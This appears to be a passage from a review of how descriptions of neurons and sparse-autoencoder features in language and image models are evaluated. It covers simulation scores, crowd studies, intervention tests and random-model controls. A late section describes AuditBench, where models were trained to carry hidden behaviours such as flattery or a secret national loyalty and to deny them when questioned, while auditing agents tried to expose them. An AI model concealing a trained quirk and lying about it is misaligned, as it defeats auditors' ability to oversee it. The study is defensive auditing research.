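Bills and colleagues found that descriptions written by people scored higher than GPT-4's. The reader was still a language model, so this shows that GPT-4's descriptions could have been better, but doesn't show that people could use them. To check for hidden codes that only a model could read, the team also asked people which descriptions they preferred, and they preferred the ones that scored well. High-scoring descriptions are therefore unlikely to look like nonsense to people. But these preferences may not show whether a description helps, since Hase and Bansal found that students'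 ratings gave little indication of whether an explanation helped them.

Atkinson and Feucht report a similar comparison for MAIA, a system that describes neurons in image models by running its own experiments on them. MAIA's developers built artificial neurons whose functions they knew. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions of these neurons to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to human-written ones. Because the functions were known, these preferences could be checked against a correct answer, which real neurons lack.

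*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of showing the explainer the texts that most activate a GPT-2 neuron. One was OpenAI's original list of tokens and activations. Another, called Summary, gave the plain text followed by the strongest tokens. The other three put brackets around the strongest tokens in the text. One of these also listed those tokens, and another listed them with their activations.

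Five of the researchers then judged the resulting descriptions. For each of 48 neurons, they looked at the neuron's activations, rated five descriptions from 1 to 5 without knowing where each came from, and picked the best. They did this themselves because they thought judging descriptions takes too much attention and expertise for crowd workers. OpenAI's descriptions of these neurons had all scored above 0.35. The table shows the ratings next to average simulation scores for a larger sample of such neurons, with a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator.

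| Format | Rating, GPT-3.5 as explainer | Score, GPT-3.5 as explainer | Rating, GPT-4 as explainer | Score, GPT-4 as explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original | 3.49 | 0.242 | 4.37 | 0.228 |
| Summary | 4.31 | 0.293 | 4.40 | 0.225 |
| Brackets | 4.05 | 0.260 | 4.27 | 0.224 |
| Brackets and list | 4.20 | 0.283 | 4.35 | 0.217 |
| Brackets, list and activations | 3.84 | 0.279 | 4.31 | 0.222 |

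With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the rankings from people and from the simulator largely agreed. Summary came first in both, brackets with a list second and the original format last. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the formats differed little in either evaluation.

However, people rated GPT-4's descriptions higher than GPT-3.5's in every format, while the simulator gave GPT-4's lower scores. Lee and colleagues were comparing formats and don't discuss this difference. The simulator may work better with descriptions written by a model of its own family because the two models share habits of phrasing. But the two explainers described different samples of neurons, and people rated their descriptions in separate rounds, so the comparison is only suggestive.

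People rated GPT-4's descriptions above 4 out of 5 on average, although the simulator's predictions from such descriptions had a correlation of only about 0.22 with the neurons' real activations. A person who sees a description next to the activations can check whether it fits the marked words without having to work out where else it would lead them to expect the neuron to be active.

### A scorer meant to stand in for human judgment

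Choi and colleagues call their scorer "a proxy for human judgment", but they trained it on neuron activations, not on human judgments. The scorer is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to read a description and a text and predict the neuron's true activation at each token, on OpenAI's scale from 0 to 10. The descriptions came from GPT-4o-mini. The first round of training used randomly chosen descriptions, and the second used only those that the first version of the scorer rated best. The scorer therefore learned how a language model's phrases correspond to activations. It is small and fast enough to rate descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in the same Llama model.

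The study compared its automatic descriptions with a person's. Four experts wrote descriptions of a few neurons, and the one whose descriptions scored highest, a member of the team, then described 100 randomly chosen neurons in six hours. On new texts, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's 0.55. The expert wrote about three descriptions per neuron and could revise them after seeing their scores. So the expert was also writing for the scoring model, and the comparison shows only whose descriptions it scored higher.

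Because the scorer had trained on descriptions like those it was scoring, the team repeated the test with a Llama-3.1-70B that had no such training. The averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, but the automatic descriptions led by a little over 10 percent with both simulators. If their lead had depended on a code that only the trained scorer could decode, it should have shrunk, so this is modest evidence against such a code.

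Choi and colleagues warn that the trained scorer could pick up patterns that mean nothing to people and favor descriptions that people find harder to interpret. To address this, they suggest collecting the activations that people predict from a description and training the scorer on those. That would require having people predict a unit's activity, which none of these studies had done.

### Crowd workers who marked what a description names

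The largest of the human studies, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), tested descriptions of neurons in two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. Mechanical Turk workers saw a description and 15 images at a time, and selected the images that contained the described concept. The researchers then correlated these labels with the neuron's activations.

This resembles detection with a human reader, except that the workers labeled concepts instead of predicting activity. For a description such as "snowmobile", the two tasks give the same answers if the reader assumes that the neuron fires on every snowmobile and nothing else. The answers differ when a description is vague or when a reader would expect some snowmobiles to activate the neuron more than others. Still, the labels are better evidence than ratings of how well a description fits. In an earlier version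 of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) pointed out that most crowd studies had shown people only the images that activate a neuron most strongly, which measures recall alone.

One judgment of one image costs $0.004, so having three workers label all 50,000 images in the dataset would cost $600 for a single description. A small random sample would cost less, but most concepts are rare, so it might contain none of the relevant images. The researchers therefore used SigLIP to guess where the concept appears, and showed workers more of the images that were likely to affect the correlation. They corrected for this by giving those images less weight in the calculation, so an image ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random sample counts a tenth as much.

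The study tested 1,000 descriptions for $2,160, using 180 images per description and three workers per image. The descriptions came from five methods applied to 100 neurons in each classifier, and each was a single concept or phrase. Linear explanations, cut down to one concept, did best but still averaged only about 0.2. Methods that rely on large language models, including MAIA, did no better than simpler ones. The researchers say this is because these methods describe only the images that activate a neuron most strongly and because the quality of their descriptions varies more.

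In a test with known answers, the workers were wrong about 23 percent of the time, perhaps because they spent only about 15 seconds on 15 images. The researchers therefore replaced a simple majority vote with the probability that the concept is in the image, using Bayes' rule to update a prior probability with the three answers. One version uses a prior of 5 percent for every image, and the version behind the main results uses SigLIP's own estimate.

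SigLIP can then outvote the people. If it is 99 percent sure that an image shows a snowmobile and all three workers leave the image unmarked, the odds fall from 99 to 1 to

99 × (0.23 / 0.77)³ ≈ 2.6

to 1, so the probability that the snowmobile is there is still about 73 percent.

The table shows how much this matters for the neurons of ViT-B-16. The first column comes from an automatic evaluation on many more neurons, so only the ranking of the methods can be compared across columns. INVERT describes neurons with labels from the dataset, and Describe-and-Dissect is another method that uses a language model.

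| Method | SigLIP alone | Workers, same prior for every image | Workers, SigLIP's estimate as prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanation | 0.297 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.185 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| MAIA | 0.150 | 0.056 | 0.126 |
| INVERT | 0.134 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.105 | 0.069 | 0.090 |

With SigLIP's estimates as the prior, the scores more than double for some methods, and the order of the methods matches SigLIP's ranking. Without them, MAIA drops to last place, although the last three methods are too close to rank. Linear explanations still come first, but on this classifier their lead over CLIP-Dissect could easily be chance. SigLIP also chose the concepts for the linear explanations, so the results of the human study match those of the automatic one partly because the same kind of model contributed to both.

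Combining the workers' answers with SigLIP's makes sense for judging accuracy, because at this budget the combined estimates were more accurate than either alone when the researchers checked them against the dataset's labels. But correcting for workers' mistakes removes evidence that a test of understanding would need. If people can't tell which images fit "Alpine ibex", their mistakes are noise in a measurement of the neuron, but they also help show whether people understand the description. On the real descriptions, workers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would produce (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.19 for one classifier and 0.27 for the other). Some of the disagreement was carelessness, since three of the researchers reached 0.77 on the test concepts, where the workers had reached 0.40. Some of it came from the descriptions, such as MAIA's "Undetermined Selectivity", which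 no one can look for in a photograph.

### Accuracy without understanding

Supporters of automated scoring can reply that the score is meant to measure whether a description is accurate, not whether people understand it. "Fires on places in the Pacific Northwest" is true or false of a neuron whether or not a particular reader knows where Puget Sound is. In this view, a simulator with broader knowledge is a better measuring instrument. This fits the stated goal of Choi and colleagues, who want a description that accurately predicts a unit's behavior.

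This is a good reply about accuracy, provided the simulator interprets the words in their ordinary sense. If a simulator takes "formal language" to mean long words of Latin origin, the score measures how accurate that interpretation is, and the phrase in its ordinary sense may not describe the unit. Comparing several unrelated simulators helps detect such an interpretation, unless they all share it.

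The reply doesn't cover the claim that a unit is interpretable, which normally means that people can make sense of it. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that the usual procedure mixes together the writing of a description, its testing and the interpretability of the feature. A feature may have an obvious pattern that the explainer missed, so a low score doesn't show that people would find the feature meaningless. A high score for a description that uses terms like "off-policy" shows that the feature has a describable pattern, but not who could understand the description.

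### Experts as judges and people as predictors

DECODE, the system that Kim and colleagues built, brings people back as judges. They argue that language models both write and grade descriptions, so an error common to both can go unnoticed. DECODE gives each feature descriptions from three explainers and scores from three automated tests. An expert then works through three stages:

1. The expert compares features with similar directions and rejects pairs that split one concept arbitrarily, such as two features that each fire on a random half of the mathematical terms.
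2. For the remaining features, the expert reads the activating texts, works out the pattern, and checks whether the descriptions match it.
3. If they don't, the expert decides where the fault lies. The feature may fire on texts with nothing in common, or the explainers may have missed a pattern in the spelling or the context.

Nobody can do this for every feature, so a classifier learns from the expert's decisions and labels the rest, and the system suggests which features to inspect next. In a case study with three experts and 16,384 features, Kim and colleagues report that the system could find failures efficiently and identify their source.

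Expert review guards against some shared errors. DECODE treats agreement between explainers as a sign of reliability, but it also uses automated scores and human inspection, since explainers may agree because they have the same biases. The experts, however, read the activating texts and look for the pattern before they judge the descriptions. Their verdict shows whether a specialist accepts a description as a summary of the evidence, but not whether someone who had only the description could say when the feature fires.

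In at least one large study, people predicted the activity of neurons without reading descriptions of them. Oikarinen and colleagues cite this study, by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023). Participants saw the images that activated a neuron most and least, then judged whether a new image would activate it strongly. The experiment tests whether people can see a pattern in what activates the neuron.

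Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, propose a common framework for evaluating the field's claims. The measure most relevant to human readers is explanation utility, which is

accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

This is the gain that Hase and Bansal measured in their students.

To apply the measure to a unit, an experimenter has to decide what people see when they don't have the description. If they see only a list of texts and have to say which ones activate an unknown feature, they can do little but guess, so even a crude description such as "the word 'stop'" would look useful. The better comparison may be with people who see a few activating texts, as in Zimmermann's study. If they predict as well as people who read the description, the description adds no understanding,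 though it may still save time for someone searching through a million features.

Such a study would be cheap. Testing 100 features on 50 texts each, with three readers per text and two conditions, would take 30,000 judgments. That would cost $120 at the price Oikarinen and colleagues paid per image, or $1,200 at ten times that price. Finding suitable readers would be harder. Crowd workers may do badly on descriptions that need specialist knowledge, as Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge, and experts know enough about how features behave to fill in gaps in a description that other people could not.

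## Predicting one neuron instead of a model's decisions

In Hase and Bansal's experiment, students predicted decisions that a classifier's users care about, such as whether it would call a review negative. A simulator that predicts an activation of 10 on the word "Canada" is instead predicting a number inside the model that users don't see or act on.

Predicting a neuron's activations instead of a model's decisions made testing much easier. One run of the model gives the true activation for every token, so researchers can check a description against thousands of activations without recruiting participants. But a good score now leaves more questions unanswered. The neuron may have no influence on what the model writes, or its pattern may come from the text and not from anything the model learned. Even if neither is true, knowing the description may not help a reader predict or correct the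 model's behavior.

### Neurons that respond to a concept without controlling it

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) tests OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons in two modes. The observational mode treats a description as a prediction that the neuron fires on every phrase that fits the description and on no others. A neuron described as "years between 2000 and 2003" should have a positive activation on "2001" and none on "pizza".

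The audit sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. To find descriptions that were too broad, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each neuron's description and write a sentence around each. To find ones that were too narrow, they searched a large collection of text for phrases on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those phrases fit the description. The researchers checked the sentences by hand and judged over 95 percent valid.

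On average, the neurons fired on 64 percent of the phrases that fit their descriptions (precision), and the descriptions covered 50 percent of the phrases on which the neurons fired (recall). The average F1 was 0.56. For example, the neuron for "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday, and the neuron for four-digit years fired on 1959 but not on 2003.

These error rates don't contradict the high simulation scores. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, while the simulation score gives weak activations little weight, and OpenAI's claim for a score of 0.8 concerned only a neuron's top-activating behavior. More worryingly, the correlation between F1 and simulation score was −0.1, so a higher score didn't indicate a better description. But all 300 neurons had scores between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little variation to correlate,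 so a description scoring 0.9 could still usually be better than one scoring 0.2.

The researchers also tested whether several neurons with similar descriptions capture a concept better together than alone. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the activations of a few neurons to recognize phrases that fit a description. The table gives the average F1.

| Neurons | One, no probe | One, with probe | Two | Four | Sixteen |
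|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by their descriptions | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Chosen at random | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

The description clearly helps in choosing a single neuron to probe. With sixteen neurons, a probe on randomly chosen ones does almost as well, which suggests that information about these concepts is spread widely through a layer.

The intervention mode tests whether a neuron passes the concept on to the model's output. It requires a prompt that the model completes correctly and whose completion depends on the concept. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which the model should complete with 2024:

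1. Run the model on a second prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the model on the first prompt, but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. Check whether the model now answers as if it had read the second prompt, with 2001.

If the model still answers 2024, the neuron isn't what tells the rest of the model which year it read.

The real tasks included converting miles to kilometers, changing the tense of a verb and naming the capital of a country. They involved numbers, verbs, times and locations, which appear in the descriptions of about 80,000 neurons. The researchers ranked these neurons in three ways: by the scores of the relevant GPT-4 descriptions, at random, and by how selectively each neuron fired on the relevant tokens of the test prompts. They then replaced the activations of groups of neurons, from the top 1 percent to all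 of them.

Neurons chosen by their descriptions had about the same effect as randomly chosen ones on most tasks. Neurons described as responding to numbers did better than random ones, but far worse than neurons chosen for firing selectively on the right tokens. The model therefore contained smaller groups of neurons with a strong influence that GPT-4's descriptions failed to identify. In the first layer, the most selective 20 percent of neurons accounted for 80 percent of the effect. The comparison favors selectivity, because the researchers measured it on the same prompts they used for the test. They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer.

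The descriptions were never meant to pass the second test. "Numbers, particularly two-digit numbers" describes when a neuron fires, and a neuron can fire on numbers while other neurons do the arithmetic. The failure matters to anyone who uses the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit, because Huang and colleagues conclude that picking neurons at random would work about as well.

### Describing what a unit does to the output

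OpenAI's ablation score alters activations inside the model, but it tests whether simulated activations can replace the real ones, and a description can score well without mentioning the unit's effect on the model's output. In intervention scoring, the researcher increases a unit's activation, has the model generate text, and checks whether the change in the text fits the description.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Paulo and colleagues had found a negative correlation between several scores that test when a feature fires and one that uses intervention. Features whose triggers are easier to describe may therefore tend to have effects that are harder to describe. The reverse also occurs, as with EleutherAI's feature that fired on assorted function words, which are hard to summarize, but promoted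 "she" and "her".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions from both sides. On the input side, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passes if the first five produce higher activations on average. The output test is a form of intervention scoring:

1. Give the model an open-ended beginning such as "I think" and let it write up to 25 tokens while the feature's activation stays fixed at a high value. Repeat with three beginnings and four strengths, which gives 12 texts.
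2. Do the same with two other features chosen at random.
3. Show a language model the description and the three sets of texts, and ask which set matches. The description passes if the language model picks the right one, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

At each strength, they adjusted the amplification so that every feature changed the model's next-token predictions by about the same amount. Otherwise a feature that simply disrupts the text more would be easier to pick out.

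The same paper proposes writing descriptions from a feature's effects. The cheaper method, called VocabProj, takes the feature's direction v and computes

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before its last step, and the matrix W_U converts an internal state into one number for every token in the vocabulary. The largest entries of w mark the tokens that the feature promotes most directly, and the smallest mark those it suppresses. An explainer writes a description from both lists. Computing w takes one matrix multiplication, but the method leaves out any effect the feature has through later layers, which may be why it did worse in early layers. The other method, TokenChange, amplifies the feature while the model processes 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most.

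Descriptions from top-activating texts scored higher than both new methods on the input test and lower on the output test, with gaps that reached 15 to 30 points in each direction. Combining all three sources of evidence worked best on both tests, except that Transluce's descriptions, which its pipeline had selected for their simulation scores, did slightly better on the input test. On the features of Gemma 2, the combination beat the next-best single method by 6 to 10 percent.

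One feature fires mainly in sentences about business and finance, and it makes the model more likely to write about war. Both facts are needed to see that it contributes to phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output descriptions of 100 features for which both had passed. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features and combined in this way for 23. For another 23, the output description was a more general version of the input one. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection.

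Descriptions of a feature's effects can also suggest what activates it. The researchers took features that Neuronpedia listed as dead because no text in its collection had activated them, and built prompts from the tokens those features promote or suppress. These prompts activated 62 percent of the dead features from the model's main internal state and 9 percent of those from its feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts contained only a start-of-text marker and one token, so it isn't clear what these features do in ordinary text.

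The output test also has weaknesses. Its comparison texts come from random features, so a vague description such as "conflict" could be enough to pick out the war feature, much as random negatives let broad descriptions pass in detection. The test also holds the feature at a high value on every token, and the resulting effect may differ from what the feature does at its usual strength on the tokens where it normally activates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues themselves call the test fairly noisy.

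Better scores on input tests do not necessarily bring equal gains on output tests. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trained an explainer using features' activations and compared its descriptions with Neuronpedia's. The explainer scored 19 points higher on an input test (68.0 against 49.0) but only 6.7 points higher on an output test (76.0 against 69.3), with a confidence interval that starts at 0.7.

### High scores for features of untrained models

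A description may be right about when a feature fires and even about what it does, while the feature reflects nothing the model learned. Heap and colleagues, whose comparison with random models came up as a control, designed their experiment to test for this. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

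- the trained model;
- the same model with all its parameters replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the originals;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model and when it leaves;
- the model as it was before its training began;
- a control in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector for every token, so that the word "papers" has a different representation each time it occurs.

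They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and used Llama-3.1-70B to write the descriptions and take the fuzzing test. The score was AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Detection showed a similar pattern. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored relatively low, but the gap between them and the trained versions narrowed as models grew. The pattern held across different autoencoder sizes and with ten times as much training data. On a model with about a billion parameters, even a tiny autoencoder that reconstructed the internal states much worse received similar scores.

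Chen found that the positions of the marks can reveal the answers in fuzzing. If Llama had relied on those positions instead of the descriptions, it would probably have done well on the control too.

The scores are probably high because a random network still represents a word such as "papers" in much the same way whenever it occurs, so an autoencoder can find a feature for it. Features of the randomized models often fired on one word, such as "trainers", "small" or "tasks". A description like "the word 'papers'" is then accurate and its high score is warranted, but it describes only the text that went into the model. When the control breaks the link between a word and its representation, the scores fall sharply.

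Heap and colleagues looked for a measure that would separate the versions and tried the entropy of each feature's activation across different tokens,

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. (The base of the logarithm only sets the unit.) In the trained models, entropy rose from early to late layers, and some features combined a high entropy with a high score. In the randomized models it was generally lower and did not rise. Entropy is a rough guide to how abstract a feature is, as the paper acknowledges. A feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" has an entropy of 0, although it depends on context.

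Heap and colleagues cite two earlier results that limit what follows from the experiment. Automated scores had distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones, and autoencoders had found far more structure in a trained chess model than in a random one. Chess may differ because a concept like a fork, where one piece attacks two others at once, doesn't correspond to any single move the way "papers" corresponds to a token.

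Retraining the autoencoder offers another check. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also obtained high detection scores from a randomly initialized GPT-2, but found that the random model's features did not reappear in an autoencoder retrained from a different starting point. The paper proposes using this stability to complement the automated score. Human labels also help, at least for images. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), scores for how well features match human-annotated concepts fell sharply for an untrained autoencoder or random activations, while another score, meant to measure whether each feature has a single meaning, hardly changed.

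The partly random autoencoders in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* did about as well as fully trained ones on automated interpretability, probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72). Probing starts with a concept that people have labeled, such as the sentiment of a review, and measures how well a few features predict the label. The paper takes these results as evidence that current tests can't certify meaningful features. But in the version that came closest in reconstruction and automated scores, each feature's direction could move away from its random start as long as its cosine similarity with that start stayed at 0.8 or above, which allows a fair amount of learning. For example, if u is the random start and v a meaningful direction at right angles to it, both of length 1, then 0.8u + 0.6v is permitted and has a similarity of 0.6 with v.

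The same paper has a cleaner experiment on artificial data, where the researchers knew the true features because they had generated them. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in real models, all four types of autoencoder accounted for 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all the most common ones. A collection of units can therefore reproduce a model's internal states fairly well without being the parts that produced them.

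### Agents doing a task with and without descriptions

Even an accurate description of a learned feature covers only one part of the model. Arora and colleagues found that people could learn which words pushed a classifier one way or the other but still couldn't predict its output, because they couldn't add up the effects. Predicting a model's output from feature descriptions is a harder version of that problem.

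Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether feature descriptions help with predicting a model's decisions. In their example, they asked Gemma 3 to explain a short program containing a function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, the model misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the researchers renamed the parameters to a and b, only 1 of 30 responses contained the mistake, so the original names had misled the model.

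An automated investigator found thousands of such behaviors in real user conversations and tried several edits to the prompt for each. The researchers turned the results into claims of the form "this edit would change this behavior". A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims were plausible because the investigator had selected each edit as worth trying.

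An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In one condition, it had only the conversation. In another, it could also make up to five queries. In each query, it chose up to 32 tokens and saw the 15 most active sparse-autoencoder features at each token, with their descriptions. This is a counterfactual simulation test with the same control as the human experiments, but an agent reads the explanations instead of a person.

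The descriptions did not improve the agent's predictions. Neither did two other tools that turn internal states into text, one of them a natural language autoencoder. This held for both models under study and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Claude as the reader. Karvonen and colleagues also had another Claude model optimize the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but the predictions still did not improve.

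The agents did use what the tools showed them. The tools sometimes revealed a relevant association, but at other times their output was misleading or left out what mattered, which offset the gains. The outputs almost always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behavior in question, but rarely connected them. For the natural language autoencoder, a language model judged that the output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the true claims. A list of active features has the same limitation because it shows what is present in the model's state, whereas predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing what the model does with it. Huang and colleagues' neurons failed the intervention test for the same reason.

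The study leaves open whether descriptions are useful for other purposes. A strong agent may already have learned most of what the features could add by reading the conversation. The researchers also barred the agents from changing the model's activations, because an agent that could do so could nearly run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

Audits for hidden behaviors are a more practical task. Karvonen and colleagues note that tools like theirs had clearly helped in earlier audits of models trained to hide a quirk. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran such audits on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior.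 The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0 percent with the best tool, which did not use the model's internals. For that tool, a second language model wrote the beginnings of many varied texts, and the agent saw how the model under audit continued them. The sparse-autoencoder tool, which listed the most active features on 50 generic prompts, helped little with any type of model. Some other tools that read or alter internal states helped with models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it.

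The tool's generic prompts may explain part of the poor result, because they may never activate the features involved in a behavior that appears only in certain situations, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty. Sheshadri and colleagues also found a wider problem, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. Some tools produced accurate evidence about the hidden behavior when the researchers tested them separately, but did not help the agent find that behavior. Agents sometimes used a tool too little, failed to separate its useful output from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a guess.

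Benchmarks for probing and monitoring usually test the features without their descriptions. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures and found that simpler baselines did better than autoencoders on several tasks. Improvements on the usual training measures did not reliably lead to improvements on practical ones. Matryoshka autoencoders, for example, reconstruct internal states slightly worse than other types but are much better at keeping separate concepts in separate features.

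*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) built a monitor that predicts from a model's internal states whether an agent is about to use a tool. A probe on the raw states was more accurate than one on sparse-autoencoder features. The researchers still kept the features, because a person reviewing an alarm can look up the labels of the features that contributed to it. This is a sensible reason to want descriptions, but the accuracy comparison doesn't show whether the labels help reviewers. Testing that would take an experiment in which reviewers handle the same alarms with and without the labels.

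### When a per-unit score would be worth having

None of these task experiments could replace a per-unit score. Each investigation in Karvonen and colleagues' study of prompt edits cost one or two dollars, whereas detection with Llama 70B costs about 0.6 cents per feature at the prices Paulo and colleagues estimated. A research group can therefore score every feature in a million-feature autoencoder for around $6,000, but it can't run a million investigations, which would cost $1 million to $2 million.

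The best case for the score is therefore as a component test. A radio factory tests transistors before assembly because a bad one is likely to make the radio fail, even though good ones don't guarantee that it works. Similarly, an audit that relies on a wrong description may go wrong, and an easily run test that removes the worst descriptions could prevent this. Errors like those Huang and colleagues found would then be a reason to improve the test, for example by including harder negatives.

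Engineers can tell that a transistor test is useful because radios built from transistors that pass it fail less often. To validate scores for neuron descriptions in the same way, someone would have to show that higher-scoring descriptions lead to more success on tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for a similar link when they limited proxies to cases that human experiments had validated, and Colin and colleagues found that a popular measure of heat maps did not track how useful the maps were to people.

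Researchers could test this directly in the audits by giving one group of agents the sparse-autoencoder tool with the real descriptions and another group the same tool with shuffled ones. If the two groups did equally well, the descriptions would be contributing nothing, whatever their scores. If the real ones helped, the researchers could repeat the audits with only high-scoring descriptions and then with only low-scoring ones. AuditBench ran 16 audits on each of its 56 models for every tool, or 896 per tool. If the audits were independent, that would be enough to detect a difference of about 6 or 7 percentage points in most experiments. Repeated audits of one model aren't independent, so the real threshold would be higher.

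The evidence so far is mixed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the partly random autoencoders that nearly matched trained ones on automated scores also nearly matched them on probing and editing, so in that comparison the score was a fair guide to performance on the tasks. But the negative correlation that Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite suggests that keeping only the features that score best on descriptions of when they fire could discard some of those whose effects on the output are easiest to describe. A component test also has to give roughly the same result when repeated on the same component, and van der Ben and colleagues found that a new random sample of texts was enough to change which features scored best.
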